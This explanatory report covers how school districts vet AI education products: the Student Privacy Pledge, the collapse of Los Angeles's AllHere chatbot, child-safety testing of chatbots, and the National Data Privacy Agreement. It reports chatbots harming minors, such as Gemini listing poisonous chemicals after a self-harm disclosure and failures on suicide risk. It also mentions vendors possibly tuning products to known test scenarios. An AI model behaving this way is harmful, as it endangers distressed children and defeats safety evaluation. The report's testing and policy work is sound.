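The Student Privacy Pledge was the best-known badge in school software for a decade. The Software & Information Industry Association and the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, launched it in 2014. Companies that signed promised not to sell students' personal information or use it to target advertising, to collect and use it only for authorized educational purposes, and to maintain reasonable security. More than 400 companies eventually signed.

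Signing the pledge had some legal weight, because breaking a public promise may be a deceptive practice, which the FTC and state attorneys general can pursue. The Forum looked at applicants' privacy policies but did not audit what they did with data. In 2015, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complained to the FTC that Google was breaking the pledge by collecting students' browsing records. The Forum publicly took Google's side.

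The first company the Forum removed was Illuminate Education, in 2022, eight years after the launch. Illuminate's grading software had been at the center of a breach that exposed the data of about 820,000 current and former New York City students. The Forum concluded that Illuminate had apparently broken the pledge's security promise by failing to encrypt all of its student data, and referred the company to the authorities. The breach was already public by then, so the badge gave no warning to districts that had relied on it when choosing Illuminate.

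In 2025 the Forum retired the pledge, citing changes in technology and law. By then many states had written similar promises into statutes, and the 2014 text had no useful guidance on generative AI. The pledge did have some value, because it gave regulators a promise to hold companies to and made a ban on selling student data the industry's normal position. But a buyer vetting a vendor could learn from it only that the company had been willing to sign.

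### Which evidence districts trust

Research on school purchasing suggests that districts often give a colleague's opinion more weight than formal evidence. In a 2014 study for the nonprofit Digital Promise, researchers at Johns Hopkins University found that district leaders relied heavily on peer recommendations and their own pilots. In a 2017 survey of 515 educators and administrators by Michael Kennedy of the University of Virginia and colleagues, only 11 percent said they would rule out a product that lacked peer-reviewed research. Both studies concern whether products help students learn, and both predate current AI products, so they are only a rough guide to how districts judge safety.

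Trusting another district's recommendation is reasonable because that district has used the product with children and has nothing to sell. But it may have chosen the product on someone else's recommendation, so ten endorsements can rest on one inspection.

The certificates also overlap. SOC 2 and ISO 27001 cover much of the same ground, as do the 1EdTech seal and the Common Sense rating. A vendor with all four has been through repetitive reviews, none of which tested its chatbot. In 2024 seven education organizations, including 1EdTech and CoSN, agreed on five shared indicators of quality: safe, evidence-based, inclusive, usable and interoperable. These give buyers a common vocabulary and make gaps easier to spot, but the reviews behind the badges remain separate, and a small company still has to work out which badges the next district will want.

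### The collapse of "Ed" in Los Angeles

Los Angeles Unified, the country's second-largest district, hired the startup AllHere in 2023 to build an AI chatbot called "Ed", under a contract worth up to $6 million. Ed was meant to give each student a personal learning plan and answer parents' questions. Superintendent Alberto Carvalho launched it with much publicity in March 2024. About three months later, AllHere ran out of money and furloughed most of its staff, and the district, which had paid about $3 million, switched the chatbot off. AllHere went into bankruptcy in Delaware, and its biggest asset was the Los Angeles contract, according to the Miami Herald.

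The district had chosen AllHere through a competitive bid, which compares proposals and prices but does not by itself establish that a bidder is solvent or can build what it proposes. AllHere's earlier business was mainly a chatbot that sent families messages about attendance, a much simpler product than the one it proposed.

In the summer of 2024, Chris Whiteley, AllHere's former senior director of software engineering, told the education news site The 74 that the chatbot put students' personal information into its prompts even when the question didn't require it, shared those prompts with outside companies that had no need for them, and sent seven out of eight requests to servers abroad. He said this broke the district's data rules, and he took his concerns to its inspector general. These are one insider's allegations, but his job put him in a good position to know how the chatbot handled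 data.

Federal prosecutors charged AllHere's founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft in November 2024. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* (2024), she took nearly $10 million from investors after claiming revenue of about $3.7 million for 2020, when the true figure was about $11,000. She also allegedly falsely claimed customers, including New York City's schools. Smith-Griffin pleaded not guilty that December. Law360's *USA v. Smith-Grffin* records that by April 2025 she was in talks with prosecutors to resolve the case, and the Miami Herald later described her as apparently negotiating a plea.

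In February 2026 the FBI searched the district's headquarters, Carvalho's home and the Florida home of Debra Kerr, the saleswoman who had closed the Los Angeles deal. Kerr and Carvalho had been friends since the 2000s, the Miami Herald reports. The school board put Carvalho on leave, and he resigned in June. The authorities have not said what they are investigating, but the investigation appears to concern the AllHere contract, according to the Associated Press' *Los Angeles schools superintendent resigns after FBI search* (2026). As of May, prosecutors had charged neither Carvalho nor Kerr, Hylo News Miami (2026) reports.

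A financial check had the best chance of stopping the purchase, if the district had done it independently. *AllHere Founder Faked Financial Consultant Emails, Defrauded Investors, Federal Prosecutors Allege* (Fittes, 2024) reports that prosecutors also accuse Smith-Griffin of faking emails from the company's financial consultant, so asking AllHere for its accounts might not have been enough. The district would have needed to get audited statements directly from the auditor or call the customers on AllHere's list. If that list was the one investors saw, a single call to New York would have been enough. References from satisfied customers would have been less useful. The most natural district to consult was Miami-Dade, which Carvalho ran until 2022 and which had also bought from AllHere.

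A disclosure form for personal ties between the vendor's staff and district officials would have put the friendship on record before the vote. Nobody has shown that the friendship affected the award, but disclosing it would have given the board a reason to ask for a second opinion on the company's finances.

A privacy questionnaire like New York's would have included a question about AllHere's subcontractors, and an honest answer might have exposed the data sharing. A false or careless answer would probably have passed, as would a published privacy policy that earned a high rating. SOC 2 auditors might have noticed the data sharing if AllHere had included privacy in the audit. A block on unapproved tools would not have stopped Ed, because it was the district's own flagship tool. A behavioral test would not have helped much either, since a chatbot can give a child a good answer while sending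 her details to a server in another country.

The district could have checked Whiteley's account most reliably by creating a few fictitious students, asking Ed some ordinary questions, and recording what data left AllHere's system and where it went. It could not have done this before signing, because Ed did not exist yet. It would have had to make the launch conditional on a second review and withhold enough of the payment to give AllHere an incentive to pass.

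## Testing how an AI product behaves with students

The school edition of Google's Gemini has a privacy seal and a poor safety rating, both from the nonprofit Common Sense Media. Its *Privacy Evaluation for Gemini in Google Workspace for Education* (2025) awarded the seal after a review of 14 of Google's published policies. Its *Gemini K–12* (2026) rated the product "high risk" after testers talked to it. When a tester on an under-18 account mentioned self-harm, Gemini responded appropriately, but in the next exchange it gave the tester a detailed list of poisonous household chemicals.

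The two verdicts don't conflict, and the testers also praised Google's privacy protections. A privacy policy covers what the company may do with a conversation, not how the chatbot will behave in it. The model generates each reply from the vendor's instructions and whatever the student has typed so far, so the reply to a distressed twelve-year-old isn't written until she sends her message.

### How to build a behavioral test

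A tester needs realistic situations, someone to play the student, a rule for grading the replies and a pass mark. For the situations in *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), twelve clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17. Each scenario gives the teen's age and history, the people who could help, the teen's opening message, the facts the teen reveals only later, and what a safe reply would include. A second clinician checked each one for realism. The researchers then split the conversations at key moments, which produced 983 variants. For example, if a chatbot suggested telling a parent, the teen agreed in one copy of the conversation and refused in another.

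The researchers had an AI model play the teen, with instructions to text in short, casual messages and adapt to the chatbot's replies for up to 20 exchanges. This made it possible to run 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. Clinicians called the simulated teen "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments, a decent result, though the sample is small. Common Sense Media instead has its own staff test products on accounts set up as children's. Torney concedes in *Making AI safety evaluations smarter* that a researcher with a test account "still isn't a teen living their life alongside the product". But every test of this kind relies on a stand-in, because the alternative is to experiment on children in crisis.

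Tests that stop after one reply are easy to run, but they make the product look safer than it is. Common Sense Media researchers and Stanford psychiatrists tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI on 13 mental health conditions for *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025). The chatbots often answered a single explicit statement well, but did much worse in long conversations where the symptoms came out gradually. Mock and colleagues found that failures on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse also rose by 10 to 12 percentage points when the simulated teen pushed back against a limit, and this happened with more than 80 percent of the chatbots. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) presents a Chinese benchmark with 100 multi-turn conversations, in which even the best model often failed under what the paper calls relational pressure. A student applies this kind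 of pressure by begging a chatbot not to tell anyone.

A pass mark of 98 percent means little if two honest graders disagree on one reply in five. In *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), parents judged whether chatbots' replies were acceptable, and when a second parent regraded 30 of the replies, the two agreed on only 78 percent. The researchers then used a panel of three AI models, calibrated against human verdicts, to grade all the replies. AI graders can also disagree with people. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a model's grades exactly matched experts' on 77 percent of 30 items.

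Narrower questions make grading more consistent, because two people who disagree about whether a reply was "acceptable" will rarely disagree about whether it named a crisis line. For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, published in October 2026, three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance which of 390 prompts called for a crisis resource, and chose 201. Testers then recorded whether each reply named a hotline, a professional or a trusted adult, but they did not measure how often graders agreed. A district that uses a model as grader should also have people regrade a random sample, including replies that the model passed, because the model may fail to recognize the same problems as the chatbot.

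Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* sets the best-known pass mark, which requires a product to detect at least 95 percent of clear crisis disclosures. The organization also does not average its scores, so good homework help can't make up for missed warning signs of suicide.

It has been less consistent about false alarms. In July 2026 it argued that offering crisis resources to someone who doesn't need them does no harm. In October it reported that ChatGPT had offered them on 27 of 30 ADHD prompts where its experts saw no need, and warned that teens may stop reading such messages. The October position is better for schools because a counselor may have to answer every alert.

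### What the published tests covered

A district can make little use of a score unless it knows which edition of the product the testers used. Torney writes that most evaluations call the underlying model directly through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses to reach the model. Testing this way is cheap, but it leaves out the vendor's instructions, filters, crisis features and age settings. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) makes the same criticism of the mental health benchmarks that appeared in 2025.

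Those missing parts can change the result greatly. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock and colleagues ran every conversation twice, once with default settings and once with instructions that gave the user's age and told the model to focus on safety. The instructions cut the failure rate across 22 safety criteria from 43.3 to 24.9 percent, and failures involving emotional dependence from 54 to 15 percent. But they barely reduced the most dangerous failures. The chatbots still failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52 percent of the time, and to self-harm about 75 percent of the time. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) likewise found that models replied better to children aged 7 to 11 when told the child's age. A vendor can therefore make a product that is safer than the bare model.

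Few published tests cover a product that a district would buy for students. Besides *Gemini K–12*, Common Sense Media (2025) assessed four AI assistants for teachers, including Khanmigo and MagicSchool.

| Tester | Product and date | Edition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | Gemini K–12, January 2026 | School, for students and teachers | High risk |
| Common Sense Media | Four teacher assistants, August 2025 | School, for teachers | Moderate risk |
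| Common Sense Media | Four chatbots used for mental health support, November 2025 | Consumer | Unacceptable risk |
| Common Sense Media | Google Search's AI features, July 2026 | Consumer, on children's accounts | Unacceptable risk |
| Common Sense Media | ChatGPT for Teens, October 2026 | Consumer, mainly on teen accounts | Unacceptable risk |
| Mock and colleagues | 18 chatbots, November 2026 | Models, through APIs | 43.3% of criteria failed; 24.9% with teen-aware instructions |
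| Krishna-Kumar and colleagues | Seven models, June 2026 | Models, not school products | 2% to 58% of replies unacceptable |

Only four of the twelve categories in *CAREBench* involve a child who is using the AI; the other eight involve people trying to use it to harm a child. A district worried about distressed students should ask for the scores on those four. *EduZone* (2026) fits a school's needs more closely because it covers both students and teachers and ties its test questions to the curriculum.

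Common Sense Media's *Google Search* assessment got the most attention. Between May and July 2026, testers ran 2,624 interactions on accounts registered to an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old. They tried AI Overview, the summary above the search results, and AI Mode, a chatbot inside the search engine. For each feature, 214 prompts clearly called for a hotline or a medical referral. AI Overview provided one in 58 percent of those cases, and AI Mode did so in 77 percent.

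Those totals combine very different results. AI Mode scored 96 percent on suicidal thoughts, which would pass. AI Overview scored 11 percent on mania, and when a tester boasted of three days without sleep, it replied "grindset locked in!" AI Mode completed all 180 homework assignments testers gave it. The testers used consumer accounts, but the features also appear on school-issued Chromebooks, and Common Sense Media reports that school administrators can't turn them off.

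eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists* (2026) reports Google's objections that people don't normally search the way the testers did and that many of the reported failures did not recur. The first objection is weak because a crisis test has to use messages that most children never send. As for the second, failures may not recur partly because the product's answers vary. When testers repeated identical history questions, 43 percent drew materially different answers, so a bad reply may well not reappear when a tester repeats the question. A buyer should therefore save every transcript and base the contract's requirements on failure rates rather than on whether the vendor can reproduce a particular failure.

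A consumer rating is sometimes a fair guide to a product's school edition. Common Sense Media's testers concluded that Gemini K–12 was the consumer version with features added to comply with school privacy law. It received the same "high risk" rating that Common Sense Media's *Google’s Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025) had given the consumer editions for children. Consumer ratings are a poor guide to products that other companies build on the same model. Common Sense Media's *Claude* (2026) rates Anthropic's app for adults as a moderate risk, but a homework tutor built on Claude could be safer or riskier.

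### How many clean trials are enough

The English standards leave the amount of testing open, but a buyer can calculate it. Suppose a chatbot fails in a fraction *p* of high-risk conversations. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set that chance to 5 percent and solve for *p*:

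(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The result is called the 95 percent upper bound because, if the true failure rate were any higher, a test with no failures would occur less than one time in 20. The chatbot could still be failing 1 percent of the time after 300 trials with no failures, or 0.1 percent of the time after 3,000. At a rate of 0.1 percent, about 20 out of 20,000 high-risk conversations with students would go wrong.

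The self-harm clause drafted earlier would therefore screen out a bad product but could not show that a product is very safe. It requires that the chatbot never describe a method in 200 conversations, but a chatbot that passes could still do so in 1.5 percent of conversations. The clause also requires a proper response to at least 98 of 100 disclosures. A chatbot that scores exactly 98 could still mishandle about 6 percent of disclosures, and one that mishandles 5 percent would pass about 12 percent of the time.

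Requiring 3,000 clean trials can also reject chatbots that are safer than the limit. A chatbot that fails exactly 0.1 percent of the time has only a 5 percent chance of passing, and one that fails a tenth as often would still be rejected about a quarter of the time. A vendor who knows this will ask the district to tolerate one failure, and the district would then need about 4,750 trials to support the same limit. At five minutes each, even 3,000 conversations would take one person 250 hours, so a test on this scale almost has to use a simulated student and an automated grader.

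These limits assume that the trials are independent, but real trials aren't. If a chatbot fails one scenario, it will probably fail the variants too. *SAFE-Teen* has about 900 conversations for each chatbot under each set of instructions, but they come from only 106 scenarios. A record with no failures would support a limit of 0.3 percent if the conversations were fully independent, but only about 3 percent if conversations from the same scenario always passed or failed together. The actual limit is somewhere between, and a buyer who wants a lower one should pay for more scenarios before more repetitions.

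The formula also applies only to the kinds of conversation tested. If no tester writes in Spanish, even 3,000 clean trials don't measure how the product behaves in Spanish. The formula assumes perfect grading too. If the grader catches only three out of four failures, the limit after 300 apparently clean trials rises from 1 percent to 1.3 percent.

### What an update does to the result

A failure rate applies only to the version of the product that was tested. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, while Common Sense Media was assessing ChatGPT, so its testers could run the same 201 crisis prompts before and after the launch. The new teen mode was a set of instructions, filters and features, not a new model or a separate app. The share of replies that named a crisis hotline fell from 33 to 23 percent overall, and from 63 to 3 percent on depression prompts.

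Other results improved. The share of replies that encouraged the teen to involve a trusted adult rose from 87 to 94 percent, and the share of replies about substance use that named a hotline rose from 4 to 58 percent. The testers can't separate the effect of teen mode from any change OpenAI made to the underlying model over the same weeks. Whichever was responsible, a school's July test would no longer have described the product its students were using in September.

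After an update, the count of clean trials restarts at zero. Rerunning the old conversations can quickly reveal new failures, but the vendor may have tuned the product to them, so a new acceptance test needs new scenarios. Torney says a full assessment can take weeks and that the product may have changed by the time the assessment comes out. A district could run a short automated test after every update it learns of and save the slow, expert-graded test for major changes and renewals. Otherwise, it has to persuade the vendor to keep the same version for a school year.

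Published ratings can also become outdated. Tech & Learning's *Navigate AI with New Risk Assessments from Common Sense Media* notes that the rating for Gemini's teen version changed from low risk to high risk after the article first appeared. A district that had copied the original rating into its approved list would still have had the product listed as low risk.

### Who should run the test

The vendor can test its product at the lowest cost, and it has evidence that nobody else can see. *Building Effective Safety Guardrails in AI Education Tools* (2025) describes how the makers of Aila, an AI lesson planner for teachers, tested it. Before launch, they compared their automated moderator's judgments with those of human experts on existing lessons. After launch, they could also draw on 45,000 lessons that users had created, which an outside tester would not have had. Their reviews found cases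 that needed more work, such as lessons on events too recent for the model's training data. But a vendor that tests its own product also picks the scenarios, grades the replies and decides which results to release, while trying to make a sale. Its report is worth having, with the failed runs included, but schools shouldn't rely on it alone to decide whether to buy.

A district isn't selling the product, so it has less reason than the vendor to overlook its faults, although officials who have publicly championed a product, as Los Angeles did with Ed, may not be eager to find them. A district can also create ordinary student accounts in the exact edition and settings its students will use, which outside researchers often can't. But its staff usually lack practice at misusing AI products. In *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (2026), educators who built chatbots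 tended to test them by acting like the cooperative students they hoped to teach. They tested 91 percent of the intended kinds of use that later came up, but only 26 percent of the adversarial kinds.

The study's remedy is to run at least one test conversation each for students who want the answer, want their essay written, probe the rules, try a jailbreak or try to hide their use of AI. Any district could do that in an afternoon. The tests would catch an obviously bad product, though they would be far fewer than 3,000 trials.

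An independent laboratory can afford clinicians and a large set of scenarios. Common Sense Media now tests through its Youth AI Safety Institute, which launched in May 2026 with a budget of $20 million a year, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (2026). The budget also covers standards and research, so it doesn't show what one test costs, but its size suggests that this work is far beyond a single district's means.

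The Institute rates products from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Tech Policy Press reports that its funders include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. It discloses that it takes industry money, and according to TEACH Magazine its advisory board excludes current employees of funders. It also gave ChatGPT for Teens its worst rating, which suggests that OpenAI did not buy leniency. Still, a district relying on a rating or a benchmark should check who paid for it. *CAREBench* comes from a company, Handshake AI, and *SAFE-Teen* comes partly from another, Vals AI.

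Independent testers also depend on access to the product. Google flagged and removed many of the accounts that Common Sense Media had set up as children's accounts. Google offers outside evaluators a test environment, but the product may behave differently there. Testers who work without the vendor can also get the setup wrong. In the ChatGPT assessment, more than a dozen new accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating without triggering an alert to the linked parent. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and that some of these had not been linked that long. Common Sense Media stands by its interpretation, but the finding is weaker for those accounts, while the hotline counts are unaffected. A buyer can avoid this kind of dispute by having the vendor confirm the account settings before the test without showing the vendor the questions.

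A consortium can combine these advantages by hiring the laboratory and having its member districts supply the student accounts. If a proper test cost $60,000, for instance, 30 districts would pay $2,000 each. The vendor could reasonably contribute to the fee, but the consortium would need to choose the evaluator and own the results, because a laboratory that depends on vendors for repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Because districts configure products differently, the report would have to list the version, age settings and enabled features so that each member can tell whether the result applies to its own students.

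## The standard data privacy agreement and how it spread

Districts that want to share the cost of a test can look to the National Data Privacy Agreement (NDPA), a model contract that one district signs with a vendor and other districts can then join. It covers only students' data, but districts in most states now use the consortium behind it, so the agreement is a good guide to what organized buyers can get from vendors.

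### From Massachusetts to a national contract

A group of Massachusetts districts founded the Student Data Privacy Consortium in 2015 to pool their knowledge and bargaining power. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The First National Model Student Data Privacy Agreement Launches* reports that few districts could afford lawyers and technologists to negotiate with hundreds of vendors, and that vendors received terms that didn't fit their products. For example, a company that deleted records as soon as it had finished with them could not also promise to return them all at the end. Small companies without lawyers might sign terms they knew they couldn't keep.

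The consortium is part of Access 4 Learning, a nonprofit whose members include districts, states, education ministries and software vendors. Districts take part through state alliances, which adapt the agreement to their state's law. According to Access 4 Learning's *National Data Privacy Agreement v2* (2025), the consortium began with one common set of clauses, but states soon asked for their own versions. Many of them borrowed from California and Massachusetts, and eventually 13 states had agreements so similar that a national agreement seemed feasible. Lawyers, district officials, companies and nonprofits, including the Forum, spent more than a year writing it. The consortium released it in the summer of 2020, when it had alliances in 29 states.

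Version 2 followed in April 2024. The current text, version 2.2, dates from 19 November 2025, according to EdLaw's *National Data Privacy Agreement (NDPA)*, and comes in three variants. Access 4 Learning's guidance from earlier that year explains how they differ:

| Variant | Who can change the terms | Whether other districts can join | Vendor's badge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nobody | Yes, the vendor has to allow it | "Standard" |
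| Vendor-Specific | The vendor and a district, if the state alliance approves the changes or lets districts approve them | Yes, if the vendor agrees | "Modified" |
| District-Modified | The vendor and one district | No | None |

Any negotiated change must go in one attachment, Exhibit H. Terms that a state's law requires go in another, Exhibit G, which is the same for every district in the state.

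Older versions remain in use. Access 4 Learning still lists version 1 templates for several states and version 2 templates for others. Coursemojo, whose literacy tool Sumner County tried, signed version 1 with a Boston charter school more than a year after version 2 came out. That agreement, Excel Academy Charter School and Coursemojo's *Standard Student Data Privacy Agreement* (2025), covers 15 states. A district that joins an existing agreement should therefore check which version it is getting.

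### The main clauses of version 2.2

Mark Williams, of the school law firm Fagen Friedman & Fulfrost, wrote the *Standard Student Data Privacy Agreement* with members of the consortium. Under the agreement, student data and all copies of them remain the district's property. These data include anything the vendor gathers, creates or infers about a student, such as a chatbot's inference from a conversation that the student is depressed.

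The vendor may use the data only to perform the services listed in the agreement, or as the district instructs. It can't sell the data or use them to target advertising. If another company buys the vendor, the data can transfer to the new owner, which has to take on the same obligations. The vendor must tell the district within 60 days of the sale, and the district may end the agreement if it reasonably believes the new owner can't meet the terms.

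Subprocessors must accept protections at least as strict as the vendor's own, but a click-through agreement is enough, and the vendor doesn't have to name its subprocessors. So a district's signed NDPA for an AI tutor may not identify the company whose model the tutor uses.

The vendor marks at least one of seven recognized security frameworks, such as the federal NIST Cybersecurity Framework, as one it follows. It doesn't have to produce a certificate, and it may switch frameworks if it notifies the district. The vendor must notify the district within 72 hours of confirming a breach and describe the data and the students affected. A vendor that is slow to confirm a breach can therefore delay the notice without breaking the agreement.

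The audit clause has become weaker for districts. In 2020, the Future of Privacy Forum worried that the first version could allow several districts to audit one company at once. Under version 2.2, the vendor instead arranges its own security audit or assessment every year and after a breach. A district can get the report, with redactions, on ten days' notice after signing a confidentiality agreement. The vendors' complaint was fair, since no small company can host hundreds of inspections. But a district can't verify a promise about data use from outside, and the standard text no longer gives it access to the vendor's systems. The confidentiality agreement may also prevent it from sharing what it read with neighboring districts.

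The vendor has 60 days to delete data after a written request or after the agreement is terminated. If the contract simply lapses, the vendor may follow its own deletion schedule until the district asks. A district that stops using a product should therefore send a written request. The agreement includes a form the vendor can use to confirm in writing that it has disposed of the data.

The termination clause is stronger than most. If one side breaks any term, the other may end both the privacy agreement and the purchase contract without showing that the breach is material or allowing time to fix it. But the agreement sets no smaller penalty, so a district whose vendor deletes records a month late can complain, sue or give up the product.

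### Training AI on student data

Version 2.2 has no clause on AI or on training models. EdLaw's *NDPA v2.2 Standard*, a clause-by-clause guide, confirms this and notes that districts wanting to ban such training must add the ban, typically through Exhibit G or the purchase contract.

A vendor that trained a general-purpose model on identifiable conversations would probably be breaking the clause on permitted use, because that training is not a service to the district. The vendor could more plausibly argue that using them to improve the district's own tutor is part of the service.

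The vendor has more freedom with de-identified data, which no longer reasonably identify a student. It may use them for "research, development, and improvement" of its educational products, even after the agreement ends or the district asks for deletion. It may not try to re-identify anyone, must follow federal guidance on removing identities, and generally can't share the data with outsiders other than subprocessors. Within those limits, it can apparently train its tutor on what students have typed. Conversations are much harder to de-identify than test scores, because a student may mention her street or her brother's illness while asking about fractions.

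Colorado's alliance has added a ban on vendors training AI models on student data, which appears in the state's Exhibit G to Delta County School District and Acadience Learning's *Student Data Privacy Agreement* (2026). The exhibit also cuts the deletion period after a request to 30 days and has the vendor state whether another district has ever ended a contract with it over similar security obligations. Acadience answered no. These terms improve on the standard text, but the ban covers data that identify a student, so it probably still allows training on de-identified conversations. A district that also objects to that needs a clause that explicitly mentions de-identified data.

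### How other districts join

The General Offer of Privacy Terms, or Exhibit E, lets other districts adopt the privacy terms that one district has agreed on with a vendor. When the first district and the vendor sign the full agreement, the vendor also signs a standing offer of the same terms to other districts in the state, or in all the states that the agreement covers. The first district uploads both documents to the consortium's online registry. A second district finds the offer there, signs a form and sends it to the vendor, which doesn't have to sign again. The second district and the vendor still need a purchase contract for the price and other terms, because the offer covers only privacy.

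The registry saves districts much of the clerical work. The Student Data Privacy Consortium's *Exhibit E’s*, a training guide, shows a district how to search the offers available in its state and create the form for the one it wants. Another guide, *How to Add an Agreement as an Originator*, tells districts to check first for an existing agreement, because each signed Standard NDPA should have only one originating district.

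Vendors could once sign the Standard agreement without making the offer. Version 2 made the offer compulsory, so a vendor that wants to limit its terms to one district now has to use a different variant (Murray, 2024, *NDPA v2*). Older offers let the vendor withdraw after three years. Version 2.1 of Access 4 Learning's *Standard Student Data Privacy Agreement* allows withdrawal only if the privacy laws or the vendor's services change materially, and only for districts that have not yet accepted.

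When a district and a vendor negotiate a modified agreement, a standing offer gives the vendor more reason to resist concessions, because any concession to the district may extend to the whole state. Districts that later accept the offer take on the first district's negotiating mistakes, unless the alliance catches them.

The same arrangement lets a vendor add a product by sending an addendum to every district that has signed, provided the product replaces an old one or offers capabilities the vendor didn't have before. Districts now have 30 days to review such an addition (Murray, 2025, *NDPA v2.1*). If a district doesn't object in writing by then, the addition becomes part of its agreement. If the notice arrives in July, while the person who reads such notices is on vacation, a new AI module could easily be added without review.

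### MagicSchool in the registry

MagicSchool, one of the AI assistants for teachers that Common Sense Media tested, appears many times in the registry. MagicSchool's *General Offer of Privacy Terms* (2024) offered other Illinois districts the terms that the company had agreed in May with the Adlai E. Stevenson high school district. A later MagicSchool purchase contract for Illinois states that the district has either signed the state's NDPA or joined another district's through Exhibit E.

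New York needed a separate agreement. In September 2024, MagicSchool signed a *General Offer of Privacy Terms* based on its agreement with the Maine-Endwell district, and ten months later the data protection officer of the small Waterford-Halfmoon district accepted it. In Texas, MagicSchool made its offer (2025) through the Northside district in February, and Lubbock-Cooper joined in October. Districts can also join an offer made in another state. A district in Turner, Maine, joined MagicSchool's offer (2025) through Livingston, New Jersey, less than three months after it was made.

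So the "national" agreement still spreads largely state by state, and a vendor has to sign several originals. That is much less work than negotiating with 13,000 districts. Waterford-Halfmoon only had to find the right form and sign it.

Some MagicSchool documents in the registry do not contain the shared terms, so a parent who finds a vendor's name there has to open the file to learn what the vendor promised. One Illinois district used its own addendum, filed in January 2025, in which MagicSchool (2025) attests that it is requesting only the minimum data necessary. MagicSchool's *Order Form* (2025) for the Thomas Metcalf School applies the company's own terms of service unless the parties have signed something else. Its *New York Education Law Section 2-d Compliance and Parent's Bill of Rights* (2024) supplements the company's own privacy addendum.

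The registry also has a "Declined" entry, which Access 4 Learning defines as a case in which the district and vendor reached no agreement and the district doesn't use the product. That could help the next district, which would otherwise spend weeks emailing the vendor before learning that it had refused.

### What changed for vendors

The Student Data Privacy Consortium reports that districts and vendors have "executed and subscribed to" more than 222,000 standard agreements since 2016. Wallis's *Testimony to the Vermont House Commerce Committee* (2026) gives 275,000, while CPO Magazine's *Privacy Shouldn’t Depend on Your ZIP Code*, by a staff member of the cooperative that runs Washington State's alliance, gives 131,000. The consortium's own count is the safest to use, as long as readers know what it includes. It counts each district that joins an agreement separately, so a vendor with 300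 participating districts adds about 300 to the total. It also includes agreements from the past ten years, many of which have presumably expired, since version 1 agreements commonly lasted three years.

The consortium also estimates that the agreements have saved districts and vendors over $111 million. It calculated this by assuming that each of the 222,000 agreements spared each side one hour of a lawyer's time at $250. The true figure could be higher, since a contested negotiation takes far more than an hour, or lower, since many districts would otherwise have clicked "accept" without paying a lawyer.

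There is good evidence that vendors' contracts changed. Wallis, the technology director of Vermont's Mount Mansfield district, showed legislators the agreement he signed in 2023 with Corel, whose graphics software his middle schools use. Corel did not design that software specifically for schools, but it accepted the same limits on selling data, 72-hour breach notice and deletion deadline as companies that sell only to schools. Acadience accepted Colorado's ban on AI training. Khan Academy directs New York districts to an agreement it has already negotiated, which they can join by signing Exhibit E. For these companies, a data privacy agreement has become a routine part of selling to schools.

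The evidence that vendors handle data differently after signing is much weaker. The number of signatures and the estimated savings don't measure whether a vendor deleted a record on time or stopped sending data to an advertising company. Even if a vendor did improve, the contract may not be the reason. By the time the NDPA came out, 43 states had passed more than 130 student privacy laws in five years, and many of these required the same practices. To separate the contract's effect from that of the laws, a researcher would need to compare vendors' data practices before and after they signed, ideally in states whose laws had not changed.

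The benefits to vendors are clearer. They deal with a familiar text instead of a new one from each district, and they can advertise a badge. They no longer have to admit auditors from every district under the standard terms, and they can keep using de-identified data. They also help write the agreement, since the committee that drafts a new version has up to two representatives of vendors, two of state alliances and two neutral members. Districts probably could not have persuaded so many companies to sign without concessions like these, but the concessions make the NDPA a compromise with the industry, so it does not include everything schools would want.

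Small vendors may have gained less. The Future of Privacy Forum warned at the launch that small vendors often have little chance to negotiate terms that don't suit them, and that the agreement could become a barrier to entering the market. The Vendor-Specific variant lets them avoid an unsuitable clause if they can find a district and an alliance willing to discuss it.

### What the agreement leaves out

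The NDPA has no term on the accuracy, tone or safety of what a product tells a child, so a vendor could comply fully even if its chatbot gave a student instructions for hurting herself. The most relevant provision covers disclosure in emergencies. The vendor may alert an authorized school counselor about a student in danger, but it can't give the student's information to an outside crisis service unless the district has permitted it or an authorized district employee has declared a health or safety emergency. A district that buys a chatbot with crisis features should decide in advance who that employee is.

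The NDPA is a privacy agreement and shouldn't be faulted for not being a safety standard. Access 4 Learning does not even guarantee that it complies with every applicable privacy law. The danger is that a busy district will treat a signed NDPA as approval of the whole product.

The Vendor-Specific variant creates another risk because Exhibit H overrides both the standard clauses and the state's terms in Exhibit G wherever they conflict. A vendor can't use it to avoid a statute, but it could, for example, ask for 30 days instead of 72 hours to report a breach where state law allows it. Other districts might then join the agreement on those weaker terms. The "Modified" label doesn't show whether the changes favor the vendor or the students, so a district has to read them to find out. Westford Public Schools and Clever's *Standard Student Data Privacy Agreement* (2025), which covers 14 states,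 carries that label.

The consortium has tried to limit this. Alliances control which changes can spread, and every edit has to appear in Exhibit H, which a district can read much faster than a whole contract. Access 4 Learning also warns in its guidance that agreements that break the registry's rules will be deleted from it. These protections are sensible, but they still depend on someone at the alliance noticing that a change is harmful.

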